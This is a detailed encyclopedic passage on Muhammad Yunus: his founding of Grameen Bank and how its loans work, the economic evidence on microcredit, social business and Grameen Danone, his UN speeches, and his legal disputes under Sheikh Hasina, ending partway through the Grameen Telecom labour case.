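# Muhammad Yunus: Grameen Bank, the Nobel Peace Prize and the leadership of Bangladesh's interim government

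## From economics teacher to founder of Grameen Bank

Muhammad Yunus (born 28 June 1940) is a Bangladeshi economist who founded Grameen Bank, a lender to the rural poor. He ran the bank from 1983 until 2011, when the government removed him, citing his age. He and the bank shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006. He is known for microcredit, the practice of making very small loans to poor people without collateral. He has held public office twice. In 1996 he served for just under three months in a temporary cabinet, where he was responsible for primary education, science and the environment. From 8 August 2024 to 17 February 2026 he led Bangladesh's interim government as Chief Adviser, a role equivalent to prime minister.

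Bangladesh was the eastern half of Pakistan until it won a war of independence in 1971. Two rival parties have since dominated its politics: the Awami League of Sheikh Hasina, whose father Sheikh Mujibur Rahman led the independence movement, and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). Neither party trusted the other to hold a fair election, so in the 1990s the country adopted caretaker governments, non-party cabinets that took over around each vote. Parliament abolished these governments in 2011, under Hasina. She governed from 1996 to 2001 and again from 2009 until 2024, when an uprising overthrew her government, which Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Bangladesh* calls "autocratic". The BNP has been in power since February 2026.

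### Education and the independence campaign

Most accounts of Yunus's early life come from Yunus himself, chiefly from his late-1990s autobiography, Yunus and Jolis's *Banker to the Poor*. He grew up over his father's jewellery shop in the port city of Chittagong and studied economics at Dhaka University, which he found dull, taking a BA in 1960 and an MA in 1961. At twenty-one he returned to Chittagong College, where he had studied, to teach economics to people almost his own age.

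He stayed until 1965 and ran a factory on the side. East Pakistan bought its packaging from West Pakistan, so he persuaded his father to back a packaging and printing plant, borrowed from the government's Industrial Bank and hired a hundred workers. The plant made a good profit. His father disliked debt so much that he had him repay the loan early. The bank then offered them 10 million taka for a paper mill, which his father refused. Yunus, a jeweller's son with a project proposal, had got his own first loan immediately. He later spent decades complaining that banks lend only to people who already have something.

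In 1965 Yunus went to the United States on a Fulbright scholarship, spending a summer in Colorado before starting at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. His master's programme was less demanding than the degree he already had, so the university moved him to doctoral courses. He studied under the Romanian economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and became his teaching assistant. Yunus credits him with two lessons that he used in building Grameen: understand the concept before the formula, and distrust complicated answers to simple problems. He received his doctorate in 1969 and taught at Middle Tennessee State University until 1972.

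On 25 March 1971 the Pakistani army moved to crush the independence movement in Dhaka. The six Bengalis from East Pakistan who lived in and around Nashville met the same day. One wanted to wait for more details. Yunus declared himself a citizen of Bangladesh and said he would consider anyone who did not join him an enemy of the country. They all joined. Each put in $1,000 and pledged a tenth of his salary every month until independence. As the group's spokesman, Yunus went on local television to ask Tennesseans to write to Congress opposing military aid to Pakistan, and within days he was in Washington painting placards for a demonstration at the Capitol. He also edited a newsletter for the cause from his home.

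Yunus returned to Bangladesh in 1972 to take a post at the new government's Planning Commission. The job bored him, and he soon left to head the economics department at Chittagong University.

### The famine, the farm and Jobra

In 1974 famine struck Bangladesh. More starving people came to Dhaka from the north than the government's gruel kitchens could feed, and people died on pavements and doorsteps. Yunus was teaching economic theories that offered an elegant solution to every problem. "What good were all these elegant theories when people died of starvation", he asks in his autobiography. He told the same story in Oslo when he accepted the Nobel Prize (Yunus (2006), in *Nobel Lecture*).

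Yunus supported freer markets in the same lecture, but he had come to object to economists studying the economy from a distance. He had taught from a "bird's eye view" and now wanted a "worm's eye view", close enough to see how one poor household earned and borrowed. He started in the village of Jobra because it was right beside the campus. Pakistan's military ruler in the 1960s, Ayub Khan, had insisted on putting new universities outside the cities to keep students away from politics.

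His first attempt, in 1975, was a farming scheme called the New Era Three-Share Farm. It split the harvest between landowners, who contributed land, sharecroppers, who contributed labour, and Yunus's project, which supplied irrigation, seed and fertiliser. The government later adopted the idea as its Packaged Input Programme, but Yunus was dissatisfied with who had gained. *[2006] Banker to the poor* reproduces a passage of his autobiography in which he observes that the richer the farmer, the more they earned from the scheme, while women without husbands or land were too poor even to be sharecroppers. He drew a rule from this: if a programme for the poor admits people who are better off, they will push the poor out. Grameen's insistence on lending only to the poor follows from that rule.

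Yunus turned his attention to credit because of Sufia Begum, a 21-year-old who made bamboo stools in Jobra. The bamboo for a day's work cost 5 taka, which Yunus put at 22 US cents. She did not have the money, so a trader lent it to her on condition that she sell him the stools at the end of the day for 5 taka and 50 paisa. That left her half a taka, about 2 cents. She could have borrowed from a moneylender instead and sold the stools to anyone, but moneylenders charged 10% a week, and one neighbour was paying 10% a day.

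The trader made his return through the price he paid for the stools rather than through interest, because a woman who owed him for the bamboo could not look for another buyer. Yunus calls this virtual slavery and concludes that 5 taka of her own would have ended it. His account gives no market price for a stool, so nobody can calculate how much she was losing, but his reasoning holds if other buyers existed and would have paid more.

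Yunus asked a student, Maimuna, to list everyone in Jobra in the same position. Within a week she had 42 names. Together they had borrowed 856 taka (less than $27), or about 20 taka each. He gave her the $27 to lend to them without interest, to be repaid whenever they could.

The story has changed in the retelling. In Yunus's Nobel lecture, the trader and the moneylender are one person. A Time profile refers to 42 women and a first loan of $5. Yunus's autobiography refers to 42 "people" and does not specify how many were women. There is some reason to doubt that they all were, because Grameen Bank's own yearly figures show that the project had ten members in 1976, of whom 20% were female.

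Yunus thought his $27 was a poor solution, since villagers could not reasonably keep applying to the head of an economics department. He asked the bank on campus to lend to them instead. The bank replied that the poor were not creditworthy. After several months of argument, he offered to guarantee the loans himself, and the state-owned Janata Bank agreed in December 1976. By his account, the borrowers always repaid on time.

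From there the project grew quickly:

| Year | Members | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10 | 20% |
| 1978 | 290 | 24% |
| 1980 | 14,830 | 31% |
| 1982 | 30,416 | 39% |
| 1983 | 58,320 | 46% |
| 1984 | 121,114 | 56% |
| 1990 | 869,538 | 91% |

The jump after 1978 came when the central bank backed an extension to Tangail, a district north of Dhaka. Yunus still found the existing banks hard to persuade and wanted a separate one. In October 1983 the government created it by special ordinance under the name Grameen Bank, from the Bengali for "village". The table also shows that men were the majority until 1984, although Grameen is commonly pictured as a women's bank from the start. Yunus explained in Oslo that the bank came to concentrate on women because it found that loans to them benefited their families more.

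### How the loans work

The method that made Grameen famous runs roughly like this:

1. Five poor people from the same village form a group and elect a chair and a secretary. Several groups together make up a "centre".
2. The first loans go out in turn. Typically two members borrow while the rest wait some weeks to see whether those two keep up their payments. The chair borrows last.
3. Once a week a bank worker comes to the village and collects the instalments at a meeting of the centre. PBS NewsHour's *Bangladeshi economist awarded Nobel Peace Prize for micro credit lending schemes* shows one such officer, who holds his meetings in a shack.
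4. Members also put small sums into savings, which give them something to fall back on.
5. A borrower who clears her loan, usually after a year, can take a larger one.

An ordinary bank requires collateral, property it can seize, partly because it cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones and partly so that the borrower has something to lose. Grameen addresses both problems without collateral. Neighbours know who is reliable, and they choose their own groups. Members waiting for a loan have a strong reason to monitor those who already have one. A borrower who defaults cannot get the next, bigger loan, and she loses face in front of the whole centre. Small instalments also help, because a family can often pay them from its ordinary income, and if it can't, the bank worker knows within a week.

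The bank has no collateral to sell when a borrower defaults. The method works as long as few borrowers stop paying at once.

Sources disagree on whether the other four must pay when one member doesn't. *Grameen Bank*, a profile by the American website Community-Wealth, describes lending circles "where the group guarantees payment by each individual". The bank's 2009 fact sheet, *Grameen Bank at a Glance*, states that there is no joint liability of any form, and that borrowers sign no legal instrument because the bank does not wish to take them to court. Abdul Hai Khan of Grameen Trust, which spreads the model abroad, writes for the GCA Foundation (2026) of "mutual accountability and collective responsibility", which fits either version.

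The bank is the better authority on its own rules, so group members are not formally liable for each other's loans. But peer pressure can have nearly the same effect. If the bank withholds new loans from a group because one member has defaulted, the others may find it cheaper to pay her instalment and try to recover the money from her afterwards. Group members have often done this, paying a debt that was not formally theirs.

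The price of a loan has caused its own confusion. Take 1,000 taka at 20% a year, charged on the declining balance (that is, only on what the borrower still owes), and repaid in 52 equal weekly parts. She owes 1,000 taka in the first week and about 19 in the last, so on average she owes only a little more than half the loan:

$$\text{average balance} \approx \frac{1000 + 19}{2} \approx 510 \qquad \text{interest} \approx 0.20 \times 510 \approx 102$$

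The bank rounds this to 100, so she pays back 1,100 taka in all, about 21 a week. Because 100 is a tenth of 1,000, the same charge can also be called "10% flat", which sounds half as expensive. David Roodman, an economist researching the rate for the Center for Global Development's *Quick* (2010), found 16% on one page of the bank's website and 10% flat on another before he worked out that the real figure was about 20%.

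A documentary by Tom Heinemann then put the rate at 30%. Roodman replied in a later post for the Center for Global Development that this number included borrowers' own costs, such as the rickshaw ride to the meeting. He also reported that an outside examination of the bank's loans had confirmed the 20% rate (22% with compounding) and found no hidden fees. At the 10% a week that Sufia Begum quoted for moneylenders, the same loan on the same schedule would cost about 2,650 taka in interest. These figures do not show whether cheaper credit lifts people out of poverty, which is much harder to determine.

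### Looser rules, and the bank today

In the late 1990s too many borrowers stopped paying at once. *Grameen II* (MicroSave, 2006) recounts that arrears grew and more and more clients stayed away from the weekly meetings. The floods of 1998 then disrupted the bank's work in almost two thirds of the country. Lending fell from $409 million in 1998 to $268 million in 2000, and membership stalled at about 2.4 million. In 2001 the Wall Street Journal reported that a fifth of the bank's loans were more than a year overdue.

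Under the old rules, a borrower who fell behind had little choice but to catch up or stop coming. Around 2001 the bank replaced them with a looser system, often called Grameen II, in which the length of a loan and the size of the instalments could vary with the borrower's earnings. A late payer now moved to a "flexible loan" and repaid more slowly. The bank accounted for these loans fairly strictly. Under its 2009 rules, it set aside half the value of a flexible loan immediately and all of it after two years, and wrote the loan off in the third year even if the borrower was still paying. Many borrowers did keep paying, and in 2008 the bank collected 1.53 billion taka on loans it had already written off.

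Rescheduling late loans makes the bank's repayment rates harder to interpret, because it usually lowers the number of defaults a lender reports. The bank reported recovering 97.86% of its loans in 2009, but that figure alone doesn't distinguish good borrowers from generous rescheduling.

The savings side changed at least as much. Borrowers could put, for example, 50 taka a month into a pension account and after ten years take out nearly double what they had paid in, a return of around 12% a year. A deposit of 3% of each loan went into an insurance fund that cleared the debt if the borrower died. The bank also took savings from non-members. Its deposits rose from $127 million at the end of 2000 to $1.2 billion at the end of 2009, when non-members held almost half of them and deposits covered all of its lending. It had decided in 1995 to take no new donor money.

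Even the group size of five seems to have become less strict. The bank's figures show an average of exactly five members per group in 1983, slightly under five in 2002 and more than six by 2006. Between 2002 and 2006, membership nearly tripled to 6.9 million. The new rules probably explain some of this growth, though the bank was also opening branches very fast.

In November 2026 Grameen Bank had more than 10.67 million members in 81,678 villages, according to central bank figures in NewsNext's *Attacks disrupt Grameen Bank's rural lending* (2026). Outstanding loans stood at about 19,298 crore taka (a crore is ten million), or roughly $1.5 billion, and members' deposits at about 25,115 crore, roughly $2 billion. The bank describes all its members as borrowers, but only around 5.5 million of them had a loan outstanding, according to *Why is Bangladesh's Grameen Bank under attack?* (2026),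 an Al Jazeera article carried by the Dominican Republic Post. The other half had at most savings with the bank. The average debt among those with loans was about 35,000 taka, or $280.

Borrowers own 90% of the bank and the government owns 10%, a split that has changed several times since 1983. Members buy their shares with their own money, can transfer them only to other borrowers, and elect representatives to the board.

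## The Nobel Prize, the evidence on microcredit, and social business

In October 2006 Yunus and Grameen Bank won the Nobel Peace Prize in equal halves. In its *Press release* (2006), the Norwegian Nobel Committee reasoned that peace can't last unless large groups of people find ways out of poverty, and that microcredit is one such way. It added that development from below helps democracy and human rights, and that microcredit had been a liberating force for women in repressive societies. The committee wrote that Yunus's goal of eliminating poverty could not be reached "by means of micro-credit alone", but that microcredit had to play a major part.

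This was an unusual reason for a peace prize. Alfred Nobel's will mentions fraternity between nations, smaller standing armies and peace congresses. Dawn's *Nobel's definition of peace widens* (2006) reported that the choice drew criticism in some circles. The Economist thought Yunus was a poor choice and argued that naming no winner would have been braver. In Swaminomics' *The Nobel Prize mix-up*, an Indian columnist was delighted for Yunus but could not see what microcredit had to do with world peace. The columnist, who disclosed having helped to start two microfinance lenders, argued that South Asia's violence came mostly from religious and ethnic friction, and that Punjab, which had a decade-long insurrection, was India's richest state.

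Punjab shows that prosperity doesn't guarantee peace, but it doesn't show that poverty has no effect on peace. Still, the committee named no conflict that microcredit had ended or prevented. Its case depends on whether microcredit reduces poverty, a question economists have studied much more closely.

### Do the loans reduce poverty?

Yunus used to say that 5% of Grameen's borrowers rose above the poverty line in a typical year. Roodman and Morduch's *The Impact of Microcredit on the Poor in Bangladesh* (2009) traces this figure to an extrapolation from a single study, Pitt and Khandker's *The Impact of Group-Based Credit Programs on Poor Households in Bangladesh* (1998). The 1998 study became the most cited empirical study of microcredit, and economists were still disputing it sixteen years later.

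Simply comparing borrowers with their neighbours doesn't settle much. People who join a lending group may be healthier or more able than people who don't, which would make the loans look better than they are. Lenders also often pick poorer and more flood-prone villages, which would make the loans look worse. Pitt and Khandker tried to get around both problems by using a rule about land. Grameen and two other lenders, the charity BRAC and a government programme, officially lent only to households owning less than half an acre. Surveyors visited 1,798 households in 87 villages three times in 1991–92. Some villages had a lender and some had none, so the economists could compare households that had the choice of borrowing with households that did not. Very roughly, the comparison was

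$$\text{effect} \approx (\text{eligible} - \text{ineligible})_{\text{lender in village}} - (\text{eligible} - \text{ineligible})_{\text{no lender}}$$

where each term is average household spending. The subtraction removes whatever separates the land-poor from their neighbours everywhere, with or without a lender. Pitt and Khandker estimated that a household's yearly spending rose by 18 taka for every extra 100 taka that women borrowed, and by 11 taka for every 100 that men borrowed.

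Roodman and Morduch rebuilt the analysis and found several problems. One is that the lenders did not keep to the half-acre rule: 203 of the 905 borrowing households had owned more land than that before they borrowed, and Pitt and Khandker counted them as eligible anyway. (Applying the rule strictly actually strengthened the result for women, so this wasn't what produced it.)

Another problem concerns the size of the effect. Pitt and Khandker measured borrowing in logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so they treated a household with no loans as if it had borrowed 1 taka. But

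$$\log 1{,}000 - \log 1 = \log 1{,}000{,}000 - \log 1{,}000$$

so their model gives a first loan of 1,000 taka the same proportional effect as an increase from 1,000 taka to a million. No household in the survey had borrowed more than 58,800. If they had picked 10 taka instead of 1, the estimate would have changed, although the difference is worth pennies. The famous 18 taka therefore has little behind it, even if the direction of the effect is right.

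The direction of the effect is also doubtful. The statistical method looks for the effect that makes the observed data most probable, but these data produce two peaks, one positive and one slightly negative. When Roodman and Morduch dropped the 16 highest spending figures, which came from 14 households and made up 0.4% of the sample, the peaks merged into one near zero. They concluded that the question can't be answered from these data, and stressed that this doesn't show that microcredit fails.

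Pitt and Khandker disputed this. Their first strong point was that an early version of the re-analysis had the wrong sign. Roodman conceded in the Financial Access Initiative's *Response to Pitt's Response to Roodman and Morduch's Replication of, etc* that the link between borrowing and spending "now appears to be positive in our replication too". Pitt and Khandker (2012), in *Replicating replication*, then dropped their own main assumptions one at a time and reported that the original results held up "extremely well". Pitt (2014), in *Re-Re-Reply to "The Impact of Microcredit on the Poor in Bangladesh"*, objected that Roodman and Morduch had found the worst case by cutting exactly 16 observations from one end. Cutting 100 or 1,000 of the highest spenders and following the original procedure gives a positive and statistically significant effect for women.

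Pitt is right that dropping inconvenient observations is a bad habit. But the procedure that restores the result first tests whether borrowers differ from non-borrowers in hidden ways and, if it detects no difference, assumes there is none. With noisy data, such a test can easily miss a real difference. The positive results then depend on the assumption the study was designed to avoid. On balance, the study is too fragile to support Yunus's 5%, because a claim about millions of poor families shouldn't depend on 14 of the best-off households in a survey.

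### The randomised trials

Researchers can avoid most of this by choosing at random who gets access to loans. In 2015 Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman collected six such trials, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. In most of them a lender opened in randomly chosen villages or neighbourhoods and stayed out of others, and surveyors later compared the two. Banerjee and colleagues described the effects as modestly positive but not transformative. People with access to loans often invested more in small businesses, but their average income did not clearly rise.

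The economist Rachael Meager pooled the data from these six trials and an earlier one in the Philippines. In VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* (2019), she estimated that the typical effect on profits, spending and similar outcomes was around 7% of the comparison group's average. All the estimates suggest a benefit, but there is a reasonable chance that the true effect is zero. She also found that about 60% of the apparent disagreement between the trials was sampling noise, so the results apply across countries better than critics had feared.

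The average results obscure a difference between households with and without business experience. Access to credit often did nothing for households that had never run a business, while its effect on the others was larger but less certain. This finding counts fairly directly against Yunus's long-held view that everyone is a natural entrepreneur who lacks only capital.

Yunus's defenders can reasonably reply that none of the six trials took place in Bangladesh or tested Grameen Bank. A lender arriving in an Indian city in the 2000s joined other lenders already there, while Sufia Begum's alternatives in Jobra were a trader who set her price and a moneylender charging 10% a week. The trials also mostly measured the effect of having a lender nearby, and in several places most eligible households never borrowed. If one household in five takes a loan and its profits rise by 20%, average profits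 across the area rise by only 4%, which a survey can easily miss.

A family can also be better off for having the option to borrow, even if its income over the year stays the same. It may borrow to get through a bad month, to replace a cow that died, or to buy a sewing machine now instead of in two years. This argument is sound, but it shows only that microcredit is a useful financial service for poor people and was worth building. That is a much smaller claim than the one that made microcredit famous, which was that it could end poverty.

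The best recent evidence is more favourable. Cai, Park and Wang (2025), in *Microfinance Can Raise Incomes*, ran a randomised trial of a government-led programme in poor rural areas of China and found that the programme significantly raised household income and reduced poverty. They suggest it may have done better than others because the loans were larger and cheaper, borrowers repaid in one lump sum, few people had access to formal credit beforehand, and there were profitable opportunities outside farming.

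Several of these features are the opposite of the classic Grameen loan, which was tiny and had to be repaid in weekly instalments almost from the start. A borrower who must repay something next week can't put the money into anything that takes months to earn a return. *Microcredit*, a review by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, cites four trials in which more flexible repayment raised profits or household income. Grameen had loosened its own schedules around 2001, but it did so to win back borrowers who had stopped paying. The Chinese result therefore supports small loans in general more than it supports the method that Yunus made famous.

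*Graduation Through Credit?* evaluates a BRAC programme for very poor families in Bangladesh, using a long-running trial of 8,973 households. Seven years after the programme, families that had received it still had more assets and savings, and women used more healthcare. But BRAC combined subsidised credit with a living allowance, business training and health support, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the loan.

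### What the loans cost

If the benefits are modest, the cost matters a lot. Grameen's borrowers paid interest of about 20%, but for many years this did not cover the full cost of their loans. Morduch (1999), in *The role of subsidies in microfinance*, valued the bank's subsidies in 1996 at about $26–30 million, or about $13–15 for each of its roughly two million members. Morduch counted the subsidies at the "opportunity cost of capital", meaning that if a donor lends money at 2% that could earn 10% elsewhere, the 8% difference is a subsidy, even though no cash changes hands. Grameen was still heavily subsidised a year after it decided to take no new donor money because it was still using cheap funds that it already had.

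Morduch used the figures to help explain why lenders like Grameen had not sprung up on their own as private businesses, not to argue that the money was wasted. *A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh* (2003) puts the subsidy for 1983–97 at about $20 per member per year, or 22 cents for each dollar borrowed for a year, and judges that Grameen was probably a worthwhile social investment. That conclusion is tentative because the paper measures the costs directly but takes the benefits from other studies.

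Twenty dollars a year is cheap for an anti-poverty programme, and may well be worth it if it gives a family even a slightly better way to manage its money. The average is higher among other lenders. In *The Microfinance Business Model*, Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch calculated an average subsidy of $132 per borrower across 1,335 institutions in 2005–09. A few expensive lenders pull that figure up. The median subsidy was $26 per borrower, and a quarter of the institutions used none.

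### Companies without dividends

Yunus used part of his Nobel lecture to argue for a broader idea he calls social business. A social business is a company that sets out to solve a social problem and covers its costs from sales. Investors may take back the money they put in but receive no dividends or other profit. Any surplus stays in the company, to expand it or improve what it sells.

| | Charity | Ordinary company | Social business |
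|---|---|---|---|
| Who covers running costs | Mostly donors | Customers | Customers |
| Where a surplus goes | Back into the charity | To the owners, if they want it | Back into the business |
| What funders can get back | Nothing | Their money and a profit | Their money only |

Yunus argues that a donated dollar can be used only once, while a dollar put into a social business is recovered and can be used again. He also argues that managers of ordinary companies who must serve both profit and the poor will choose profit when the two conflict, and that banning dividends removes this temptation. He allows a second type of social business, a profitable company owned by poor people. Grameen Bank fits this description because its borrowers hold 90% of the shares and can receive dividends.

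The obvious objection is that few people will invest for no return, so the money will always be scarce. It helps to work out what an investor gives up. Someone who puts in $100, gets it back after ten years, and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere receives something worth

$$\frac{100}{1.05^{10}} \approx 61$$

dollars in today's terms. The other $39 is a gift. Social business therefore still runs on generosity, just less of it per dollar than charity does, and by Morduch's accounting it is a subsidy like the ones Grameen received.

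Yunus proposed a separate stock market for shares in social businesses. This would help investors find one another, but it wouldn't give them a financial reason to invest. Cull and colleagues (2009) found in *Microfinance Meets the Market* that investors seeking pure profit wouldn't have much interest in most of the lenders serving poorer customers either. But they thought microfinance needed commercial money to keep growing, and called the contest between Grameen's model and Banco Compartamos, a profit-driven Mexican lender, a false choice. That seems right. Capital that seeks no return can fund things the market won't, but there is no sign that it could replace the market, as Yunus sometimes seems to hope.

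### Grameen Danone

The best-known test of the idea is Grameen Danone Foods, which several Grameen companies and the French food group Danone founded in 2006 to sell cheap, nutritious yogurt to poor families. Its product, Shokti Doi ("yogurt for power"), contained added iron, zinc, iodine and vitamin A, which many Bangladeshi children lack. The company built a small plant in Bogra, in the north, and bought milk from local farmers. Village women bought the yogurt, sold it door to door and kept a commission. The founding agreement allowed investors a token 1% dividend, which the partners later dropped.

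An 80-gram cup of yogurt cost 5 taka. When milk prices rose sharply in 2008, the company raised the price to 8 taka. Rural sales collapsed, and many of the saleswomen quit because they could no longer earn enough to make the walking worthwhile. The company then introduced a 60-gram cup for 6 taka, with a new recipe that kept up the nutrients. The smaller cup cost the same per gram as the 8-taka one, 10 taka per 100 grams, but customers could more easily afford 6 taka on a given day.

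The company also began selling in Dhaka and other cities at higher prices to help pay for its village sales. This kept it in business, but a company founded for malnourished village children came to depend on better-off city families.

The yogurt itself seems to work. In a trial that Sazawal and colleagues published in 2013, about a thousand schoolchildren in Bogra ate either fortified or plain yogurt on school days for a year. Those who ate the fortified yogurt had better levels of several nutrients and grew slightly taller. But the children got it free and regularly at school, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the poorest families buy enough for their children to benefit, as the business needs them to.

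Grameen Danone has remained a small business. The partners had talked of fifty plants within ten years, but after ten years there was still only the one in Bogra. Its first investors tolerated years of losses, which few ordinary shareholders would have done. Danone later found a way to raise such money through a fund that keeps about 90% of savers' money in conventional investments and puts up to 10% into social businesses, so each saver gives up only a little. Yunus also ended up in court over the yogurt, in one of his many legal disputes under Hasina.

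### The three zeros at the United Nations

Yunus later made social business part of a larger programme he calls the three zeros. Addressing the UN General Assembly in September 2024 as Bangladesh's interim leader, Yunus (2024) listed them as zero poverty, zero unemployment and zero net carbon emissions. He wanted young people to grow up as entrepreneurs instead of job seekers, and asked governments and international lenders to include social business in their programmes.

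A year later the list had changed. BSS's *Chief Adviser for moving forward with dream of building 3-zero world* (2025), from Bangladesh's state news agency, gives the goals in his second speech as "zero carbon, zero wealth concentration, and zero unemployment". The United Nations summary of the speech has the same list. Ending poverty and ending wealth concentration are different aims, since a country can lift everyone above the poverty line while its richest families pull further ahead. The news agency UNB reported the new goal as zero net wealth concentration "to end poverty", which would make it a means to the old one. The new goal fits social business well, since a company that pays no dividends can't make its owners richer. But it is harder to define as a target than ending poverty, which can be measured with official poverty lines and surveys. Read literally, zero wealth concentration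 would mean that everyone owns the same amount.

Yunus made his fullest case for social business that week in a keynote speech at a separate UN event on 22 September. The Dhaka Tribune's *CA Yunus* (2025) reports that he called an economy that puts well-being above accumulating wealth "a necessary evolution" and not a utopian ideal. According to UNB, he told the audience that the movement had begun with a one-dollar loan, which is yet another version of the story of the $27 he once lent to 42 people.

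He talked about artificial intelligence in both General Assembly speeches. In 2024 he asked the world to make sure that young people in countries like Bangladesh share in its benefits, and that it does not reduce the demand for human labour, which would make zero unemployment difficult to achieve. He also warned about "autonomous intelligence", meaning AI that spreads without human intervention, and said many people have reason to think it could threaten human existence unless it develops responsibly. In 2025 he added that AI and other new technologies must not be biased, as BSS's *CA highlights economic reforms, migration, youth empowerment at UNGA* (2025) reported. He also dwelt on the digital divide, arguing that if only a few people benefit, a generation of young people in poorer countries will see itself as excluded and become "vulnerable to every harmful temptation".

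## Legal disputes under Sheikh Hasina, 2007–2024

Hasina once admired Yunus. In February 1997, during her first term as prime minister, she co-chaired his microcredit summit with Hillary Clinton, then US First Lady, and praised the "outstanding work" of Yunus and his bank. The next month, the mobile operator Grameenphone launched in her office, and she made its first call, to the prime minister of Norway. Norway and the phone business both figured in the later disputes.

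Yunus and Hasina fell out in 2007. That January the army installed a caretaker government, which said it would clean up corruption as well as hold an election. Hasina and the BNP's leader, Khaleda Zia, objected that cleaning up corruption was not its job. Yunus approved, and told the news agency AFP that Bangladeshi politicians worked only for power and that "there is no ideology here". Hasina called him a usurer who had "nurtured poverty". On 18 February he announced his own party, Nagorik Shakti ("Citizens' Power"), and on 3 May he gave it up. Some people suspected that the army was behind the party, and Hasina could easily have seen it as an attempt to replace her.

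Sheikh Hasina returned to power in 2009, and the disputes began in late 2010. Some were official reviews or civil suits and only a few were prosecutions, though accounts tend to call them all "cases" or "trials". They also ended in different ways. A court that acquits someone after a hearing has found them not guilty. A court that quashes a case stops it, often without deciding whether the allegation is true. When a prosecutor withdraws a case, there may be no ruling on the evidence.

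### The Norwegian aid money

The Tom Heinemann documentary that put Grameen's interest rate at 30% also revived a 1990s dispute over Norwegian aid. In 1996 Grameen Bank transferred 608.5 million Norwegian kroner, roughly $100 million, to a sister organization, Grameen Kalyan. About 170 million kroner of this was Norwegian aid, according to the Norwegian government's *Report on Norwegian assistance to Grameen Bank*. The Norwegian embassy in Dhaka discovered the transfer in 1997 and objected that it broke the aid agreement. In May 1998 the two sides agreed that Grameen Kalyan would return Norway's share to the bank.

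MicroCapital (2010) reported that Grameen Bank said it had moved the money to reduce its tax bill, and that Grameen Kalyan had lent all but about $6 million back to the bank at 2% interest. The bank could therefore still use most of the money, but as a loan from its sister organisation.

Norway's aid agency, Norad, reviewed the dispute, which no court heard. In December 2010 the Norwegian government announced that it had no indication of embezzlement or of anyone using the money for unintended purposes. Norad did confirm that the transfer had breached the agreement, as The Financial Express' *Grameen Bank didn't embezzle funds* (2010) reported. Hasina's government then set up its own review of the bank. Her finance minister, A.M.A. Muhith, told reporters in April 2011 that there had been no irregularities in the transfer, a more favourable conclusion than Norad's (The Financial Express' *No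 malpractice detected, says Muhith* (2011)). The breach, which the bank had settled with Norway twelve years before the documentary, was far less serious than the corruption that Awami League politicians had accused Yunus of.

### Removal from Grameen Bank

Yunus lost his job as Grameen Bank's managing director over his age. Under a 1990 amendment to the bank's law, its board appoints the managing director but needs the central bank's prior approval. The central bank approved Yunus's reappointment in August 1990. In 1993 Grameen published staff rules that set the retirement age at 60. Yunus would reach it in June 2000, so in July 1999 the board resolved, without the central bank's approval, that he could stay until the board decided otherwise.

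Central bank inspectors objected in a report dated 31 December 1999 that Yunus was over the age limit, although he was 59. He stayed on for another eleven years. On 27 February 2011, when he was 70, the central bank told Grameen in a letter that he did not legally hold his office.

Yunus and nine of the bank's directors filed two petitions asking the High Court for judicial review, in which judges decide only whether an official decision was lawful. The court dismissed both on 8 March. The Appellate Division, the upper tier of the Supreme Court, rejected Yunus's appeal in April, then agreed to let his lawyers finish their arguments, and rejected the appeal again on 5 May.

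His lawyers argued that the staff rules defined "managing director" and "employee" separately, so the employees' retirement age did not apply to him. They also argued that the central bank had consented by its long silence, and that it should at least have heard him before removing him. The judges' reasoning in the Supreme Court of Bangladesh's *Civil Petition for Leave to Appeal Nos. 640 and 641 of 2011* (2011) went roughly as follows:

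- Yunus's reappointment terms made him a regular officer of the bank, with a salary and a pension, so the staff rules covered him.
- The board could not keep him on indefinitely without the central bank's approval.
- New rules from 2001 would not have helped him even if they had applied, because they limited a managing director to a five-year term, which would have run out in 2006.
- Nobody had punished him. He had "ceased to hold" his office by law when he turned 60, so he had no right to a hearing first.

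Most of this is persuasive. A board that needs approval for an appointment shouldn't be able to avoid asking again by never setting an end date. The judges were less convincing when they treated a March 2010 letter as evidence that Yunus knew he had no right to stay. In it Yunus, then 69, proposed to hand over to a successor and become chairman, which doesn't amount to such an admission. The judges did rebuke the High Court for comparing him to a squatter, a trespasser and a usurper, and struck those words from its judgment.

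Judicial review could not settle why the central bank acted when it did. Ahmed (2011), reporting for Reuters, wrote that the bank had removed Yunus "at the government's behest". His associates called the removal retaliation for his brief political career, according to Arab News' *Bangladesh court rejects Yunus appeal against dismissal* (2011). The rule existed, but the authorities had tolerated the breach for more than a decade, including the first two years of Hasina's second term.

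The government continued to intervene in Grameen Bank after Yunus left. In 2013 it considered splitting the bank into 19 regional lenders but never did. That November, parliament replaced the 1983 ordinance with the Grameen Bank Act, which gave the central bank more control. Critics called this effectively nationalisation, although borrowers still owned most of the shares. Because Yunus had already left, the government could not justify the new law by his age.

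### The Grameen Telecom labour case

Yunus chaired the board of Grameen Telecom, a non-profit company that owns a large stake in Grameenphone. The Clooney Foundation for Justice, a legal charity, monitored his trial and published the report *Bangladesh v. Muhammad Yunus* (2024). According to company records cited in the report, Grameen Telecom's dividends from Grameenphone since 2003 came to 8,735 crore taka ($919 million) after tax. Bangladesh's Labour Act requires companies above a certain size to put 5% of their profits into funds for workers. Five per cent of those dividends would be about 437 crore taka ($46 million), a large sum for fewer than two hundred claimants.

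Workers began filing civil suits for their share in 2017. In May 2022 the company settled with them, and it later reported having paid 156 of the 164 people covered. On 9 September 2021, while the civil suits were still open, a government labour inspector filed a separate criminal complaint against Yunus and three other directors. The information minister, Hasan Mahmud, later insisted that the workers, not the government, had filed the case, but this was true only of the civil suits.

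The inspector alleged three breaches:

| Alleged breach | The company's answer | The trial court's view |
|---|---|---|
| It did not pay workers 5% of its profits | The law bars a non-profit from paying dividends, so it had no profits to share | Non-profit status does not exempt a company |
| It did not make staff permanent after probation | Their jobs depended on contracts with Grameenphone and Nokia, so they had renewable three-year terms with the same benefits | The company could not assume that inspectors had approved its own staff rules |
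| It did not follow the rules on leave | It gave more leave than the law required, and had changed its rules from January 2021 | As above |

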